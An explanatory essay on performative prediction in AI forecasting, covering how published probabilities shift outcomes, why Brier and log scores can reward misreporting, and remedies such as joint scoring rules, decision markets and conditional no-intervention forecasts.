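The AI Futures Project wants its work to have an effect. Lifland told AXRP's Daniel Filan that the group chose a scenario partly because readers find it more pressing than an abstract argument. Jasmine Sun interviewed Kokotajlo about scenarios as a method for truth-seeking and advocacy. Kokotajlo told Axios that the delay proposed in *Plan A* was worth recommending even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. In December 2025 the group moved its dates several years later, which weakened the case for urgent action. This is some evidence that it doesn't choose alarming dates to win support for a delay, as a critic could suspect.

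### A probability that is true once published

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In its example, a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A published probability is a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

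Suppose governments do more to prevent a milestone the likelier a forecaster says it is, so that publishing a probability p makes the true chance 1 − p/2. If she publishes 100%, the chance falls to 50%. If she publishes 50%, it is 75%. The fixed point is where the two numbers agree:

p = 1 − p/2, so p = 2/3

An honest forecaster would publish 2/3, but the Brier score gives her a reason not to. With q for the true chance, her expected score is

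(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = (3p/2 − 1)² + (p/2)(1 − p/2) = 2p² − 2.5p + 1

This is lowest where its slope, 4p − 2.5, is zero, which gives p = 0.625.

| Published probability | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5000 |
| 0.6667 | 0.6667 | 0.2222 |
| 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.2188 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.2500 |

The Brier score is proper only if the forecast has no effect on q(1 − q), the part of the score that comes from the event's own uncertainty. She can reduce that part by publishing a lower number, because governments then relax and the milestone becomes more predictable. Moving from 2/3 to 0.625 adds 0.004 to her expected penalty for inaccuracy but takes 0.007 off the penalty for uncertainty. The log score has the same flaw, and her best report under it is about 0.626. Both rules are proper for a forecaster without influence, but they reward her for stating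 a probability she knows to be wrong.

The size of the error depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit for the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true chance is at most the strength of the reaction times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, that limit is 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625, which equals the gap in the table. If raising the forecast by ten points lowered the true chance by only one, the gap could never exceed five points. Hardly any AI forecaster has that much influence, so this incentive is unlikely to have distorted past forecasts much. It would matter more for an official forecast that automatically triggered a pause.

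### Finding a fixed point

A forecaster who ignores her influence might still find the fixed point by revising. If she publishes 100%, sees the chance fall to 50%, publishes that and keeps revising, her forecasts run 100%, 50%, 75%, 62.5%, 68.8% and so on toward 2/3. Perdomo and colleagues proved that such repeated corrections converge if the reaction is weak enough and the scoring rule meets certain mathematical conditions. If the reaction were stronger, so that publishing p made the true chance 1 − p, her forecasts would alternate between 100% and 0% forever. Revising also works only if people can undo their reaction. Governments that had signed a treaty after the first forecast wouldn't cancel it just because the second was lower.

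A forecaster who tries to account for the reaction to her own forecast has to know that reaction in advance. Suppose the chance of the outcome is 60% before anyone reacts. Investors' reaction would raise it by a tenth of whatever number she publishes, and regulators' reaction would lower it by the same amount. If she can't tell which group will react more, she doesn't know whether to publish 67%, which would be accurate if investors dominate, or 55%, which would be accurate if regulators do.

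When forecasts are self-fulfilling, several different forecasts can each be correct once published. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives no reason to prefer 10%, even though the bank would then probably survive. A forecast of 100% would score even better, at an expected 0.054, because publishing it would raise the chance of a run to 94.6%.

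An accurate record doesn't prove that a forecaster had no influence on events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can shape outcomes and still be practically indistinguishable from them, and asks whether such predictions are valuable. If a forecast that AI would reach some capability by 2028 attracted the money that made it come true, the forecast would score very well, even though the capability might have taken much longer without it.

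### Changing how forecasts are scored

Oesterheld and colleagues looked for scoring rules that would reward honest forecasts even when the forecast affects the outcome. For questions with two outcomes, they found rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, provided there is a known limit to how strongly people react to it. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This remedy therefore doesn't work for questions about which year an AI milestone will arrive, because they have many possible outcomes.

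Spreading the influence over many people is more promising. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model of a prediction market, prices end up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. No trader alone can change the outcome much, so each does best by predicting it accurately. But the price may still settle on a harmful fixed point, such as the 90% chance of a bank run.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making forecasters compete by subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. Suppose two forecasters face the 1 − p/2 example and governments react to the average of their forecasts. The term q(1 − q) is the same for both, so it cancels, and neither can gain by making the milestone more predictable. If both publish 0.625, either can beat the other by moving to 2/3, and once both publish 2/3, neither can gain by moving.

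Hudson's proofs assume that the forecasters know the true probabilities, and his experiments use a toy environment. The method also removes only the incentive that comes from the score, so a forecaster who wants a treaty or owns shares in an AI company still has a reason to exaggerate.

### Forecasts of what each decision would do

A government could instead ask what would happen under each decision it might make, and then choose. This removes the feedback if the forecast affects the world only through that decision, but it gives the forecaster a way to influence which decision the government makes.

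An example by Othman and Sandholm, retold by Hudson, can be applied to a decision about a pause. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is 50% with a pause and 25% without, and the government will choose whichever option has the higher forecast. If a forecaster reports honestly, the government pauses and her expected log score is −0.69. If she falsely gives the pause only a 20% chance of going well, the government does not pause and her expected score improves to −0.56, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The government has made the worse choice, and nobody will score her false forecast because the pause never happened.

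Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if the government always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically fixes this problem. The problem remains when many traders bet in a decision market.

According to the summary in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a decision market is strictly proper, meaning that honest forecasts have the highest expected score, only if the decision-maker chooses at random and gives every action some chance. If the organizers then divide each score by the probability with which the chosen action was selected, the honest forecast in the pause example scores −1.26 on average and the false forecast scores −1.48.

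Governments are unlikely to let a lottery decide whether they intervene. They would have to commit to sometimes taking the option they believed was worse, and Hudson doubts that human decision-makers can often do that. A president who used a lottery to decide whether to halt AI development would find it hard to defend either result. If a pause needed China's agreement, China would have to accept the lottery too.

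Making the worse option very unlikely doesn't solve the problem. If a pause had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the organizers would have to multiply the score for that case by a thousand. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that such small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large losses.

The paper on creditworthiness describes an exception in which experts report at the same time without seeing each other's forecasts. None of them can then be sure which action will be chosen, and under certain conditions that uncertainty can replace the lottery. AI forecasters, however, publish openly and revise their forecasts after reading each other's.

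### Can a no-intervention forecast avoid the problem?

An intervention can't make a no-intervention forecast wrong, even if the forecast provoked it, because the forecast applies only if nobody intervenes. *Save 2050* recommends wording of this kind, "if no action is taken, then ...", partly because it doesn't present the outcome as fate. This wording works only if readers notice the condition, which the AI Futures Project's November headline left out.

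A forecast can still be self-fulfilling under the condition, because the condition rules out a deliberate slowdown but not a rush of investment. It also allows small slowdowns that an alarming forecast might provoke, such as those from extra monitoring.

Leaving a question unscored after an intervention can reward forecasters for exaggerating the probability. Suppose the forecast event has a 60% chance of happening if nobody intervenes, and publishing a forecast of p creates a p/2 chance of an intervention that voids the question. If organizers add up Brier scores and count a void question as zero, they treat it as a perfect forecast. An honest 60% forecast has a 0.70 chance of being scored, so its expected penalty is 0.70 × 0.24 = 0.168, while an exaggerated 70% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.1625. Organizers can nearly remove this incentive by scoring improvement over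 a constant 50% forecast, so that a void question counts as no improvement. The forecaster's best report is then just under 60%.

If a no-intervention forecast persuades people to intervene, it goes untested. The AI Futures Project could grade *AI 2027* in August 2026 only because no government had responded to it with a long halt to AI development. If a government had done so in 2025, the project could not have shown that its warning was justified.
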